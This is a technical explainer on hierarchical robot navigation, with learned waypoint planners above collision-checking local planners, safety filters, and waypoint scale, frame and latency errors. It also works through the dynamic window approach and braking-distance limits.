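# A learned planner above a collision-avoiding local planner: what the combination guarantees and what it does not

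## The two layers and the ways of joining them

Many mobile robots, along with some drones and road vehicles, navigate with two programs. The upper program is a learned planner, a trained model (usually a neural network) that takes camera images and often an instruction in words, and outputs the next place to go. The lower program is a local planner, a conventional hand-written program that drives towards that place and steers around obstacles. Researchers call this common arrangement hierarchical. In vision-and-language navigation, where a robot follows written directions through an unfamiliar building, one family of hierarchical designs alone accounts for about 54% of the methods that Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) review in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*.

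Engineers can read and test a hand-written local planner line by line, which they cannot do with a neural network. Such a planner, placed between the learned planner and the wheels, can keep the learned planner's mistakes from causing collisions, depending on how the two layers are joined. At least one common way of joining them does not provide this protection.

### The basic terms, on one delivery robot

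One example is a waist-high wheeled robot that carries parcels around an office building. Someone in the mail room loads a parcel and types "take this to the printer room, past the kitchen". The robot has a camera and a lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses), but no floor plan.

The learned planner receives the camera image and the instruction and returns a **waypoint**, an intermediate target position, sometimes with a heading. Wang and colleagues write it as a pair (r, ψ), where r is the distance from the robot and ψ is the direction relative to where the robot is facing. The pair doesn't specify a speed or a path. For example, a waypoint three metres away and 20 degrees to the left might bring the delivery robot to the mail room door.

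The local planner keeps an **obstacle map**, a current record of which nearby space is occupied, free or unknown, and updates it with every lidar scan. It uses the map and the waypoint to compute a motion, which for a wheeled robot is usually a forward speed and a turning rate. It also applies a **collision check**, which tests whether the proposed motion stays clear of everything in the map. The check covers a limited time ahead, called the **planning horizon**. At one metre per second, a two-second horizon covers the next two metres of corridor. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this horizon to distinguish a global planner, which maintains a long-range path to the destination, from a local planner, which uses nearby information to issue commands for a short horizon.

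The layers also differ in **update rate**, which is how many times per second each computes a new answer. Suppose the learned planner produces a waypoint every two seconds and the local planner produces a motion ten times a second. A robot moving at one metre per second then travels two metres between waypoints but only ten centimetres between collision checks. If someone steps out of the kitchen, the local planner can react within a tenth of a second, while the waypoint still reflects an empty corridor. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a target that was right when the model began computing can be out of date before the robot acts on it. Large models widen the gap between the two rates. Wang and colleagues tested a layered robot that called a 72-billion-parameter model on a remote server, and they found that network delay could slow the robot substantially.

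The alternative to combining two layers is an **end-to-end policy**, a single trained model that maps sensor data directly to motion commands or to a short trajectory. Many of these policies output a series of positions for the next few seconds, which an engineer can send to a local planner instead of directly to the wheels. The same network can therefore be an end-to-end policy on one robot and a learned planner on another.

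### Why the work divides where it does

Getting to the printer room takes knowledge of buildings, such as that a corridor leads to more rooms than a cupboard does, and that "past the kitchen" means going by the kitchen door, not through it. Nobody has managed to write this knowledge down as rules that work in every office. Conventional navigation software works from a coordinate or a ready-made map, and Wang and colleagues give "go to the chair beside the window" as an example of a request it handles badly.

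*Efficient Navigation in Unknown Indoor Environments with Vision-Language Models* (2025) illustrates what can happen without such knowledge. It compares DYNUS, a conventional trajectory planner, with and without a vision-language model (a model that accepts images as well as text) above it, using 15 runs through a simulated office. The model received an image of a map measuring 24 metres on a side. DYNUS alone often drove into dead ends and had to turn back. When the model chose where to head, the robot kept to the hallways, ignored small rooms while the goal was still far off, and took shorter paths.

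Avoiding collisions is a different sort of problem. The local planner needs to know where the surfaces are, how wide the robot is and how fast it can stop, but not whether the object ahead is a chair or a box of paper. Good methods for this have existed for decades. In the dynamic window approach, for instance, a program lists the speeds and turning rates that the motors can reach in the next instant, scores each for progress and clearance, and executes the best. Shen and colleagues write that such methods have interpretable decision rules and explicit safety mechanisms, but that their performance often depends on hand-tuned settings and on reliable prediction of how obstacles will move.

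Speed of response is another reason. *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a car in which a language model only chooses high-level manoeuvres, such as keeping the lane, changing lanes or slowing down. Conventional planners and controllers work out the trajectory and the steering. The language model therefore does not generate safety-critical numbers directly, and the fast control loop keeps running while the model computes.

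Wang and colleagues tested one layered system and one end-to-end system on 100 runs each, across ten real places that included a library, cafés and a garden. The layered system reached its goal in 51% of runs and collided in 7%, while the end-to-end system reached its goal in 22% and collided in 51%. The comparison overstates the benefit of layering, because the layered robot also had a 360-degree camera, a lidar and a map built during the run, while the end-to-end model had only a single camera view. Wang and colleagues warn against crediting the layering alone. Part of this advantage does come from the layered design, though, because an engineer can add a lidar to the local planner without changing the model above it, whereas a policy trained on camera images would need retraining to use one.

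The two layers' roles also overlap more than the diagrams suggest. A learned planner trained on good routes will mostly place its waypoints in open space, so it too avoids obstacles to some extent. If a run has no collisions, either layer may be the reason.

### Four ways of joining the layers

Systems differ in what the upper layer passes to the lower one and at what point they check the robot's motion against the obstacles around it.

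| Arrangement | What the learned part passes down | What checks for obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker only | A waypoint | Nothing |
| Local planner | A waypoint, which serves as a goal | The local planner, against its own obstacle map |
| Safety filter | A command or a trajectory | The filter, after the learned part has finished |
| Candidate ranking | An order of preference among paths | A collision check on each path |

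**Tracker only.** A tracker is a controller that only computes how to reach the waypoint. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) describes a complete tracker for a pavement robot. If the waypoint is Δx metres ahead and Δy metres to the side, to be reached in Δt = 1 second, the forward speed is v = Δx/Δt and the turning rate is ω = arctan(Δy/Δx)/Δt. The controller caps these at 1.5 metres per second and 0.35 radians per second, and slows the robot in sharp turns. For the delivery robot, a waypoint one metre ahead and 20 centimetres to the left gives a speed of one metre per second and a turn of about 11 degrees per second. The motion would be the same with a trolley half a metre in front of the robot, because the formula has no term for obstacles and only a different waypoint would change the result. In the pavement trials, researchers watched every run and could stop the robot at once.

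Such a system is easy to mistake for a safe hybrid because it has both a learned layer and a conventional one. *Combining Optimal Control and Learning for Visual Navigation in Novel Environments* (Bansal, Tolani and colleagues, 2019) describes "collision-free control behaviors" in its system LB-WayPtNav, but the program on the robot predicts a waypoint, fits a smooth curve to it and follows the curve without using an obstacle map. The conventional layer makes the motion smooth and keeps it within the motors' limits. Engineers call such motion dynamically feasible, but it can still take the robot into a wall. In any two-layer design, it is therefore worth checking whether any code reads obstacle data after the model outputs the waypoint. If none does, the robot relies entirely on the model to avoid collisions.

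**A local planner with its own map.** The lower layer treats the waypoint as a goal, which it may approach by any route or fail to reach. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (Chahe, Cai and Zhou, 2026) describes an example on a four-wheeled robot. The model predicts waypoints from the colour camera alone. A small program sends them to Nav2, a robot navigation package, which searches for a path and uses lidar data to avoid obstacles along it. If a waypoint is unreachable, the program tries again in the same direction at 75%, 50%, 25% and then 10% of the distance before giving up on it. A delivery robot with this arrangement would drive around the trolley, or stop short if the waypoint lay inside it.

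Some local planners use optimisation instead. Shen and colleagues describe a system in which a learned policy suggests a nearby position, and model predictive control repeatedly simulates a short stretch of future motion and picks the best controls for it. The controller tries to get close to the suggested position but treats obstacles as constraints, which it cannot violate to get closer.

A **safety filter** receives a finished command or trajectory, passes it on unchanged if it is safe, and otherwise alters or replaces it. The filter has no destination of its own. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a filter into three parts: a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that tests each proposed action, and a rule for intervening when an action fails the test. On the delivery robot, the fallback policy might be a simple **fallback manoeuvre**,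 such as braking to a stop, and the monitor could test whether the robot would still have room to brake after carrying out the next command.

Some systems use separate layers for tracking and filtering. In the simulated roundabout of *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a learned policy sets the desired speeds and headings, a controller computes the acceleration and steering needed to follow them, and a filter then corrects any output that looks unsafe.

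The drone in *A Simple Yet Effective Agent for Open-World Aerial Object Search* (2026) uses a very simple filter. Before each small movement, its controller draws a capsule around the segment ahead, as wide as the drone plus a margin. If any point from the depth camera falls inside the capsule, the drone halts without querying the model. The model then receives the stopping position as an input to its next decision, so information flows in both directions between the layers.

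Other designs try to repair the model's suggestion. *SaferPath*, by Zhang, Jiang and Chen (2026), takes a trajectory from an end-to-end policy and rescales it, multiplying all forward coordinates by one number and all sideways coordinates by another. An optimiser looks for the pair that changes the trajectory least while keeping a strip as wide as the robot along it within the permitted part of a map of drivable ground. If no pair works, the robot stops and turns towards more open space until one does.

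*CARE*, by Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025), is similar but guarantees less. It estimates obstacle positions from the camera image, treats each obstacle as a source of repulsion, and rotates the whole trajectory away from them, up to a maximum angle. It does not test the rotated trajectory. The gains are still large. One robot travelled an average of 21.7 metres before its first collision, compared with 2.0 metres without the module, and another improved from 1.4 to 4.6 metres. But these are still distances to a collision. Rotating trajectories away from obstacles reduces collisions, but a claim that none will happen requires a component that rejects any trajectory that fails its test.

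**Ranking candidates.** In the remaining arrangement, conventional code generates a set of possible paths, say 30 arcs fanning out in front of the delivery robot, and the learned part only ranks them. The program checks the paths for collisions in that order and takes the first one that passes. A poor ranking can make the robot take a longer route, but it cannot make the robot follow a path that failed the check. An experimental version of a Mars rover's path planner works this way.

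The check can also come before the ranking. *LG-VLN* (2026) first limits the choice to places that its map marks as navigable and unoccupied, that are more than a set distance from any obstacle, and that connect to the robot's current position. It then picks a waypoint from these by relevance to the instruction. This checks destinations only when they are chosen, so the robot's motion still needs a check in case someone walks into the corridor afterwards.

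In either order, the check needs to be able to veto a motion. Shen and colleagues describe a planner in which the dynamic window approach, a conventional algorithm, supplies candidate speeds and a learned policy selects one. The candidates respect the robot's limits on acceleration and turning, but the policy receives obstacle information as just another input to weigh, so it still makes the decision about safety.

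Engineers can combine these arrangements, for example by putting a braking filter beneath a local planner. If a check that can veto commands stands between the learned planner and the motors, engineers might still be able to guarantee something about the delivery robot even if they replaced the learned planner with a random number generator. Which guarantees hold for every waypoint the upper layer could produce, and what assumptions do they require about the sensors, the brakes and the people in the corridor?

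## How a learned planner produces waypoints, and what it adds

A guarantee that holds for every possible waypoint also holds for useless ones, so we can't use it to judge how much a learned planner helps the robot. That depends on how the model produces its waypoints and what happens to them before they reach the local planner. LB-WayPtNav, a 2019 system by Bansal and colleagues that puts a neural network above a path tracker, is a good starting point because each of its steps is simple.

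### One cycle of LB-WayPtNav

The robot receives a target position, such as 11 metres forward and 5 metres to the left, in a building for which it has no map. It has one colour camera. Every 1.5 seconds its program goes through the same cycle:

1. The program takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, reads the robot's forward speed and turning rate, and converts the target position into coordinates relative to the robot.
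2. A convolutional neural network, a type of network suited to images, turns these inputs into a waypoint (x, y, θ). This is a position ahead of the robot and the heading that the robot should have when it gets there.
3. The program fits a spline, a smooth curve made of third-degree polynomials, from the robot's present position and speed to the waypoint. The fit only requires solving a few linear equations, and the curve fixes the intended speed and turning rate at every instant.
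4. A feedback controller follows the curve. It compares the robot's measured state z with the planned state z* and issues the command u = K(z − z*) + k. Here k is the command that would keep an ideal robot on the curve, and K(z − z*) corrects a real robot that has strayed from it.
5. The program takes a new image and starts again, until the robot reaches the target.

In one experiment, the controller kept a real robot within 4 centimetres of the curve, although it is based on equations that leave out the robot's mass.

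Obstacles enter the system only during training. Bansal and colleagues had complete maps of two scanned office buildings, and they used an optimiser to find good routes through them. At each point along a candidate route, the optimiser added up the cost

J = (max{0, λ₁ − d_obs})³ + λ₂ d_goal²

where d_obs is the distance to the nearest obstacle and d_goal is the length of the shortest collision-free path to the target. The first term is zero as long as the robot stays more than λ₁ away from everything, and it grows steeply inside that margin. The optimiser's routes yielded 125,000 training examples, from which the network learned to predict the optimiser's waypoint from the camera image alone.

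The margin matters because the network only approximates the optimiser. When the training routes passed close to obstacles, small prediction errors caused many more collisions. A wide margin absorbs typical errors, but nothing limits how large an error can be. At run time the program also has no map to compare the waypoint with. In one test the researchers blanked out the part of an image that showed a wall, and the predicted waypoint moved to a shorter route that the wall would have blocked.

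### The 2019 results

Bansal and colleagues compared LB-WayPtNav with an end-to-end policy and with a conventional planner that builds a map from a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in its image. They ran 185 simulated episodes in a third building, then 20 trials per method on a real robot, with five attempts at each of four tasks.

| Method | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
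|---|---|---|
| LB-WayPtNav, colour camera | 80.65% | 95% |
| End-to-end policy, colour camera | 58.06% | 50% |
| Conventional mapping, depth camera | 97.85% | 40% |
| Conventional mapping from the latest depth image only | 86.56% | 0% |

The comparison with the end-to-end policy is well controlled because both networks learned from the same optimised routes and differed in whether they output a waypoint or a speed and turning rate. The waypoint version succeeded more often and moved much more smoothly. In the simulated episodes that every method completed, it took 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 19.2 for the end-to-end policy. Bansal and colleagues explain that their network only has to learn where to go next, while the end-to-end policy must also learn how to drive there.

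The conventional planner did best in simulation, where its depth images were perfect. On the real robot, the depth camera missed shiny bicycle frames, black tyres and monitor screens, and thin chair legs, so the robot drove into obstacles missing from its map. Strong sunlight through a window made the map worse. The learned planner therefore led largely because the conventional planner's depth camera worked poorly. These figures describe one depth camera in two buildings and are now mainly of historical interest. A conventional planner with a different sensor might have outperformed the learned one.

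LB-WayPtNav has no memory, so it gets stuck when it needs to back out of a route it has already started. It also assumes that the robot knows its exact position and that nothing around it moves, although it can still handle some movement. When the researchers shortened the cycle to half a second and repeatedly pushed a chair into the robot's way, the robot went round it each time.

### A learned choice of target above a conventional planner

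In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested a learned planner above a conventional one that avoids obstacles, in six homes new to the robot. The robot had to find an object of a given kind, such as a couch or a toilet, and stop within a metre of it. Over 60 episodes per system, a modular system with learned and conventional parts succeeded in 90%, a "classical" system in 80% and an end-to-end policy in 23%.

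The modular and classical systems share several components. Both recognise objects with Mask R-CNN, a trained network, and mark them on a map with 5-centimetre cells. Both use conventional software to estimate the robot's position from lidar data. Both plan routes with the Fast Marching Method, a conventional algorithm that computes shortest paths around the obstacles on the map, and replan at every step.

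The modular and classical systems differ only in where they send the robot while the object is still out of sight. In the modular system, a network trained on simulated home layouts picks a point on the map every 25 steps, based on the layout seen so far and the kind of object wanted. The classical system goes to the nearest unexplored area, regardless of the object. In one episode, the modular system reached a couch in 84 steps, while the classical system took 181 because it explored the kitchen first.

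The robots were otherwise identical, so the difference between 90% and 80% directly measures what a learned choice of target adds. That difference is six extra successes in 60 episodes, which could be luck. The success rates also measure progress, not safety, because an episode could include up to 20 collisions and still count as a success.

The end-to-end network that Gervet and colleagues tested in six real homes scored 23% there, a large fall from its 48% in simulation. They describe a fall from 77% to 23%, but the 77% is the simulation score of a different version, which they did not send to the six homes because it had failed all ten of its trials in a real home.

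Gervet and colleagues blame the difference between simulated and real images of homes. When an object-recognition network trained on simulated images was given real ones, its score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 0.45 to 0.10. The modular system's exploration network takes only the map as input, and the map looks much the same in simulated and real homes. Some of the benefit of a two-layer design therefore comes from the learned planner's input, and a waypoint model that learns directly from simulated images could lose that benefit. The modular system still failed six times, five of them because of depth errors, such as noise that closed off a doorway on the map.

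More recent papers describe a similar division. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) still lists the need for large datasets and poor transfer from simulation as major drawbacks of end-to-end methods. *VAMOS* (2025) states that conventional modular software remains the standard in complex real-world systems, and that a single general model has the difficult task of learning both where to go and what a particular robot can physically do.

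### Waypoints from a photograph of the goal

Another family of models works from a photograph that the user supplies, taken at the destination, and needs no map in metres or target position. In *GNM*, Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) trained an early example, the General Navigation Model, on about 60 hours of driving by six types of robot.

GNM takes the current camera image, the five images before it and the goal image, each only 85 by 64 pixels. It outputs five waypoints, each with a change of heading. It also outputs a **temporal distance**, the estimated number of time steps the robot needs to reach the place in the goal image. To make a training example, the researchers picked a moment in a recording and used a later image from the same recording as the goal. The correct waypoints were the positions the robot went through next. The model learned to avoid obstacles only by imitating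 drives that avoided them, because no optimiser with a map was used to produce the waypoints.

A photograph of the printer room is little use to a delivery robot in the mail room, because nothing in it is visible from there. The robot also needs a chain of stored images. Someone first drives it along the route while it records video, at four images per second in the set-up of *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation* (2024). Software turns the recording into a graph, known as a topological map, in which each node is an image and each link joins two images that the robot can drive between. On a later run the program then repeats four steps:

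1. The model estimates the temporal distance from the current view to the stored images. The image with the smallest distance shows roughly where the robot is.
2. A shortest-path search finds the sequence of images that leads from there to the destination.
3. The next image in the sequence, perhaps a view of the kitchen door, becomes the goal image, and the model outputs waypoints towards it.
4. A controller written for the particular robot follows the waypoints.

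Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) kept this arrangement in *ViNT* but built the network around a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and ran it four times a second. To handle places that nobody has recorded, they added a second model that generates pictures of what the robot might see a little further on. ViNT estimates how to reach each pictured place, and a scoring rule picks the most promising one. With this addition, the robot succeeded in 94% of indoor tests in unfamiliar places, compared with 72% for an end-to-end policy trained by imitation.

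ViNT predicts a single sequence of waypoints, which causes problems at junctions. If half the recorded drives turn left and half turn right, a network that minimises its average error tends to predict a path in between, which may run into the wall. NoMaD (Sridhar, Shah and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using diffusion. It starts from random numbers and refines them into a sequence of waypoints in ten steps, so repeated runs produce some left turns and some right turns. The researchers hid the goal image half of the time during training, so the same network can either head for a goal or explore.

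NoMaD succeeded in 98% of exploration tests, compared with 77% for ViNT with its image generator. NoMaD has 19 million parameters, and the ViNT combination has 335 million. On routes with stored images, the two systems tied at 90%. In all three models, the conventional layer only tracks the waypoints and does not check for obstacles.

### What newer comparisons found

The success rates from 2022 and 2023 have not held up well in new places. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, ran GNM, ViNT, NoMaD and two other models on two robots in five environments. No model was best throughout. On a 19-metre route across a snowy car park, GNM, the oldest and simplest of the three named models, stopped an average of 1.1 metres from the goal, while ViNT stopped 10.0 metres away and NoMaD 10.8. On a 28-metre office loop, ViNT came closest, averaging 3.5 metres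 from the goal, and each of the three hit something in at least one of its ten runs. Guerrier and colleagues suspect that the networks have become more complex without enough new training data.

Members of the same laboratory then built a replacement model, VISTA, which combines a newer image encoder with a record of the robot's recent movements. *VISTA* (Guerrier, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a grass field, in a forest and in an office. The model reached the goal in all 13 runs, while ViNT and NoMaD failed all five of their office runs. There were few runs and the model's designers ran the tests, but the gap in the office is unlikely to be due to chance.

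For robots that follow written instructions, *Embodied-Navigator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the waypoint to a pixel in a camera image. Its system, TAMP-Nav, uses a vision-language model to pick the pixel from one of four camera images. A depth camera measures the distance d at that pixel, and the formula P = d·K⁻¹[u, v, 1]ᵀ converts the pixel (u, v) into a point P in space, where the matrix K describes the camera's lens and sensor. A conventional controller then drives the robot there.

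These models seem to perform much better when they output positions as pixels rather than in metres. In simulation, Feng and colleagues trained a version of each kind on the same routes. The pixel version succeeded in 55.7% of runs, compared with 30.9% for the metre version.

In 100 real trials per system, TAMP-Nav succeeded in 60, DualVLN in 53, and StreamVLN, a language-based system, in 49. DualVLN, from *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (2025), places a slow language model above a second trained network, whereas TAMP-Nav's lower layer is conventional. The trials don't show which kind of lower layer is better, because each system used its own recommended sensors and controls, and TAMP-Nav's lead of seven successes over DualVLN could easily be due to chance.

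### Waypoints with the wrong scale

A good waypoint can still go wrong between the two layers. One cause is that GNM and its successors do not express waypoints in metres. The robots in GNM's training data had top speeds between 0.2 and 10 metres per second. To make their recordings comparable, Shah and colleagues normalised every waypoint, dividing it by a number that depends on the robot's top speed. Later models divide by the average spacing between waypoints. On moderately difficult indoor routes, a robot not in the training data covered 95% of the distance with normalised waypoints and 26% with waypoints in metres.

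The disadvantage is that the output no longer has a unit. Suppose the delivery robot's model outputs a path of four steps straight ahead and two steps to the left. With the correct step of half a metre, the robot drives two metres and turns left through a doorway. If the software assumes a step of 25 centimetres, the robot turns after one metre and faces a wall. If it assumes a step of one metre, the robot passes the doorway and turns two metres too late.

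In practice, engineers usually multiply the output by v_max/f, the robot's top speed divided by the number of control cycles per second. With NoMaD's settings of 0.4 metres per second and 15 cycles per second, one step becomes 0.4/15 metres, or about 2.7 centimetres. Nayak, Oliveira Makowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *MetricNet* that this is the distance the robot can cover in one cycle, not necessarily the real spacing of the waypoints. In five common training datasets for these models, the average spacing ranges from 11 to 81 centimetres, which is 4 to 30 times as long.

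Such a scale error can go unnoticed in a tracker that only steers towards the next waypoint, because shrinking all the coordinates by the same factor leaves the direction unchanged, and a new waypoint arrives a moment later. A local planner places the waypoint on a map in metres, so the same error puts the waypoint in the wrong place. An engineer who adds a local planner to one of these models to make it safer may therefore be the first to find out that the scale is wrong.

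Nayak and colleagues trained a network, MetricNet, to estimate the missing scale from the camera image and the waypoints. They tested it in a 20-metre corridor with obstacles, running each system five times. With MetricNet, NoMaD's score for progress along the route rose from 76% to 87%, but its collisions rose from 1.0 to 1.8 per run. A robot that gets further has more chances to hit something, but that explains only a small part of the increase. The controller also changed, from one that steered towards a single waypoint to one that drove through several in a row. The researchers deliberately put no reactive controller, such as the dynamic window approach, below the models, and NoMaD did not compare its paths with an obstacle map, although waypoints in metres make that possible. In the same corridor they also tested MetricNav, which estimates a local obstacle map from the camera image and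 uses the rescaled waypoints to steer paths away from obstacles. It had the fewest collisions of any system, at 0.6 per run.

The scale problem can also make a robot more likely to collide when it slows down. Guerrier and colleagues had ViNT steer a robot round a sharp turn in a hallway, and at 0.4 metres per second it succeeded in all three runs. When they lowered the top speed, which shortens the step, the robot consistently hit something before it had finished the turn. VISTA coped better with the change of speed because its record of recent movements helps the network relate the camera images to how far the robot has moved. It too got worse when the researchers cut the update rate to once per second.

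### Waypoints in the wrong coordinate frame

Even with the right scale, "three metres ahead" only has meaning relative to an origin and a forward direction, which together make up a **coordinate frame**. The model's waypoint is relative to the camera's position and direction when it took the picture. The obstacle map usually has a fixed frame, with its origin where the robot started. To convert the waypoint to the map's frame, the software needs to know how the camera is mounted on the robot and where the robot was when it took the picture.

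If the software has the robot's heading wrong by an angle δ (in radians), it misplaces a waypoint at distance r by about r·δ, so the displacement grows with distance. For a waypoint three metres away, an error of 5 degrees shifts it by 26 centimetres, and an error of 10 degrees shifts it by 52, enough to move it from the middle of a doorway into the door frame. A slightly twisted camera mount causes this error in every waypoint.

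The robot's estimate of its own position also drifts. Most robots estimate their position by counting wheel turns or comparing successive sensor readings, and small errors add up over a long run. This has little effect on LB-WayPtNav's waypoints, since each one is relative to the robot and lasts only 1.5 seconds. But the program uses the position estimate to recalculate where the final target is relative to the robot in every cycle, so half a metre of drift moves the target by half a metre. Models that use stored images avoid this problem because their chain of images contains no coordinates, but they can mistake one place for another that looks similar.

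TAMP-Nav depends on both an accurate depth reading and an accurate position estimate. Feng and colleagues tested the depth reading in simulation by adding random errors of 16% on average, and success fell by only 2.8 percentage points. The test was mild, because whenever an error put a waypoint inside an obstacle, the simulation used perfect knowledge of the free space to move it to the nearest free spot. They warn that severe depth errors, accumulated drift or a complete loss of position could reduce performance more.

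### Waypoints that arrive too late

Large models take time to produce an output. In *IntentNav* (2026), a vision-language model takes 0.8 to 1.4 seconds to choose each waypoint, while the robot keeps moving. The humanoid robot in *MemVLN* (2026) sends its images over Wi-Fi to a workstation and waits for it to return an action, which adds network delay to the model's own.

Suppose the delivery robot is driving straight down the corridor at one metre per second, and its learned planner takes 1.2 seconds to turn a camera image into a waypoint. The planner places a waypoint three metres ahead of where the image was taken, level with the printer room door. By the time the waypoint arrives, the robot has moved 1.2 metres and the door is 1.8 metres away. If the software measures the three metres from the robot's new position, the target ends up 1.2 metres beyond the door.

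Turning makes the error larger. If the robot also turns left at 15 degrees per second while it waits, its heading changes by 18 degrees. The software then places the waypoint 1.0 metres too far along the corridor and 1.1 metres too far to the left, which is about 1.5 metres from where it should be and, in many corridors, inside the wall.

The remedy is to store the robot's position and heading with every image and use them to place the waypoint when it comes back. The placement will be right provided that the position estimate is good. The model must also place its waypoints far enough ahead. A robot moving at speed v with a delay of τ travels v·τ before the waypoint arrives, so at one metre per second and 1.2 seconds, a waypoint set one metre ahead is 20 centimetres behind the robot when it arrives. *IntentNav* starts the next query as the robot approaches its current waypoint. With a delay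 of 1.4 seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second would have to start the query at least 1.4 metres before the waypoint to avoid stopping there.

Some systems use a second, faster network to steer the robot between the planner's updates. In *ABot-N1* (2026), a slow model marks a target pixel, and a fast one steers towards it until the next mark arrives. The robot moves smoothly, but towards a target chosen from an earlier image.

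Correcting the coordinates still leaves the picture out of date, which *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) describes as a safety-critical gap among moving pedestrians. During the delivery robot's 1.2-second delay, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.7 metres, enough to reach a waypoint that was clear in the picture. The local planner has to avoid that person using its newer obstacle map.

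## How a local planner turns a waypoint into motion without collision

The local planner on the delivery robot goes through the same cycle ten times a second. Hand-written local planners differ in the details, but many follow these steps:

1. Update the obstacle map with the latest sensor readings.
2. Enlarge every obstacle on the map by the robot's radius plus a margin.
3. Generate candidate motions that the motors can carry out.
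4. Discard the candidates that would hit something.
5. Score the rest, partly by how well they lead towards the waypoint.
6. Carry out the best candidate for a tenth of a second, then start again.

The robot's safety depends mainly on the fourth step, and some planners that otherwise look like this one leave it out.

### The obstacle map

Many planners use an **occupancy grid**, which divides the floor into small square cells. Johnsen and Levorato (2026), in *WayFinder*, fill in this grid with data from a depth sensor. Along each line of sight, their program marks the cells in front of the nearest surface as free and the cell at the surface as occupied. The cells behind the surface stay unknown.

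Systems differ in how long they keep an obstacle on the map. Stachniss and Burgard, in *An Integrated Approach to Goal-directed Obstacle Avoidance under Dynamic Constraints*, mark the cell where a laser beam ends as certainly occupied and reset it when a later reading shows it free, or after 120 seconds. Someone who crosses the corridor just before the robot turns away can therefore leave a false obstacle on the map for two minutes, but with a much shorter limit the robot might drive into a chair that has dropped out of view.

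A robot with several sensors also needs a rule for conflicting readings. *Multisensor Data Fusion for Reliable Obstacle Avoidance* (Canh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that keeps a stored floor plan, lidar data and depth-camera data in separate layers, and treats a cell as free only if all three show it as free.

Enlarging the obstacles simplifies the collision check. Suppose the delivery robot has a radius of 30 centimetres and the engineer wants a margin of 10. The program grows every obstacle by 40 centimetres in all directions and treats the robot as a single point. In a doorway 90 centimetres wide, this leaves a strip 10 centimetres wide for the robot's centre. The margin absorbs small errors in the map, the position estimate and the steering, but a margin of 15 centimetres would close the doorway.

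### The dynamic window approach

*The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1997) describes one of the best-known local planners, which drove the robot RHINO among people at up to 95 centimetres per second. Each candidate that the planner considers is a pair (v, ω) of forward speed and turning rate. If the robot holds both constant, it follows a circular arc, or a straight line when ω is zero. The formulas below are the versions that Canh and colleagues use.

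**Reachable speeds.** The motors can change the robot's speed only so much in one cycle of length Δt. If the current speed is v_c, the program considers only

v_c − a·Δt ≤ v ≤ v_c + a₊·Δt

where a is the maximum braking and a₊ the maximum acceleration. A similar pair of limits applies to the turning rate. This range of speeds is the "dynamic window", and it shifts as the robot speeds up or slows down. For a delivery robot moving at 0.8 metres per second, with both limits at 1 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the window runs from 0.7 to 0.9 metres per second.

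**The stopping condition.** For each arc, the program measures the distance d to the first obstacle along it, and keeps the candidate only if

v ≤ √(2·d·a)

A robot that brakes at rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so the condition requires this distance to be at most d. (Canh and colleagues apply a matching condition to the turning rate.) If a trolley stands 30 centimetres ahead on the straight line, the speed limit is √(2 × 0.3 × 1), or 0.77 metres per second, so the program keeps speeds from 0.70 to 0.77 and discards the faster ones. If the trolley were 20 centimetres away, the limit would be 0.63. The robot can't slow down that much in one cycle, so the program would discard the straight line. An arc that passes the trolley and has two metres of open floor ahead keeps all its speeds.

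When no candidate passes the test, the robot stays on the last arc that did, as Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) explain in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. The stopping condition is meant to ensure that the robot still has enough room to brake on this arc.

**The score.** Among the surviving candidates, the program picks the one with the highest value of

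G = α·heading + β·dist + γ·vel

The engineer chooses the weights α, β and γ. The heading term is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the direction the robot would face at the end of the arc and the direction to the target. This term is 1 if the robot would face the target and 0 if it would face directly away. The dist term rises from 0 to 1 as the clearance grows to a set distance, and the vel term is the speed divided by the top speed.

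The waypoint enters the calculation only through θ. It can change the order of the remaining candidates, but it can't restore one that the stopping condition has removed. If the learned planner puts a waypoint inside the trolley, arcs towards the trolley score well at first. As the robot gets closer, the stopping condition removes the faster speeds one after another, and the robot slows, then stops or turns aside.

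In *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, Ögren and Leonard (2002) call the method "safe by construction" but point out that one can construct cases in which the robot never reaches its goal.

### The distance needed to stop

The stopping condition assumes that the brakes act at once. In practice the sensor has to finish a scan, the program has to finish its cycle and the motors have to respond. If these take a total time τ, the robot needs a distance of

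s = v·τ + v²/(2a)

A robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. From 3 metres per second it needs 0.6 + 4.5 = 5.1 metres, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

Suppose the sensors reliably detect obstacles up to 4 metres away. A robot travelling at 3 metres per second would hit a stationary obstacle at about 1.5 metres per second, even after braking as hard as it can. To stop within 4 metres, it can travel at no more than about 2.6 metres per second. If the calculation ignores reaction time, it gives a limit of 2.8, but at that speed the robot would overrun by more than half a metre. An engineer can correct this by subtracting v·τ, the distance travelled during the reaction time, from d before applying the test. The waypoint's distance does not affect the safe speed.

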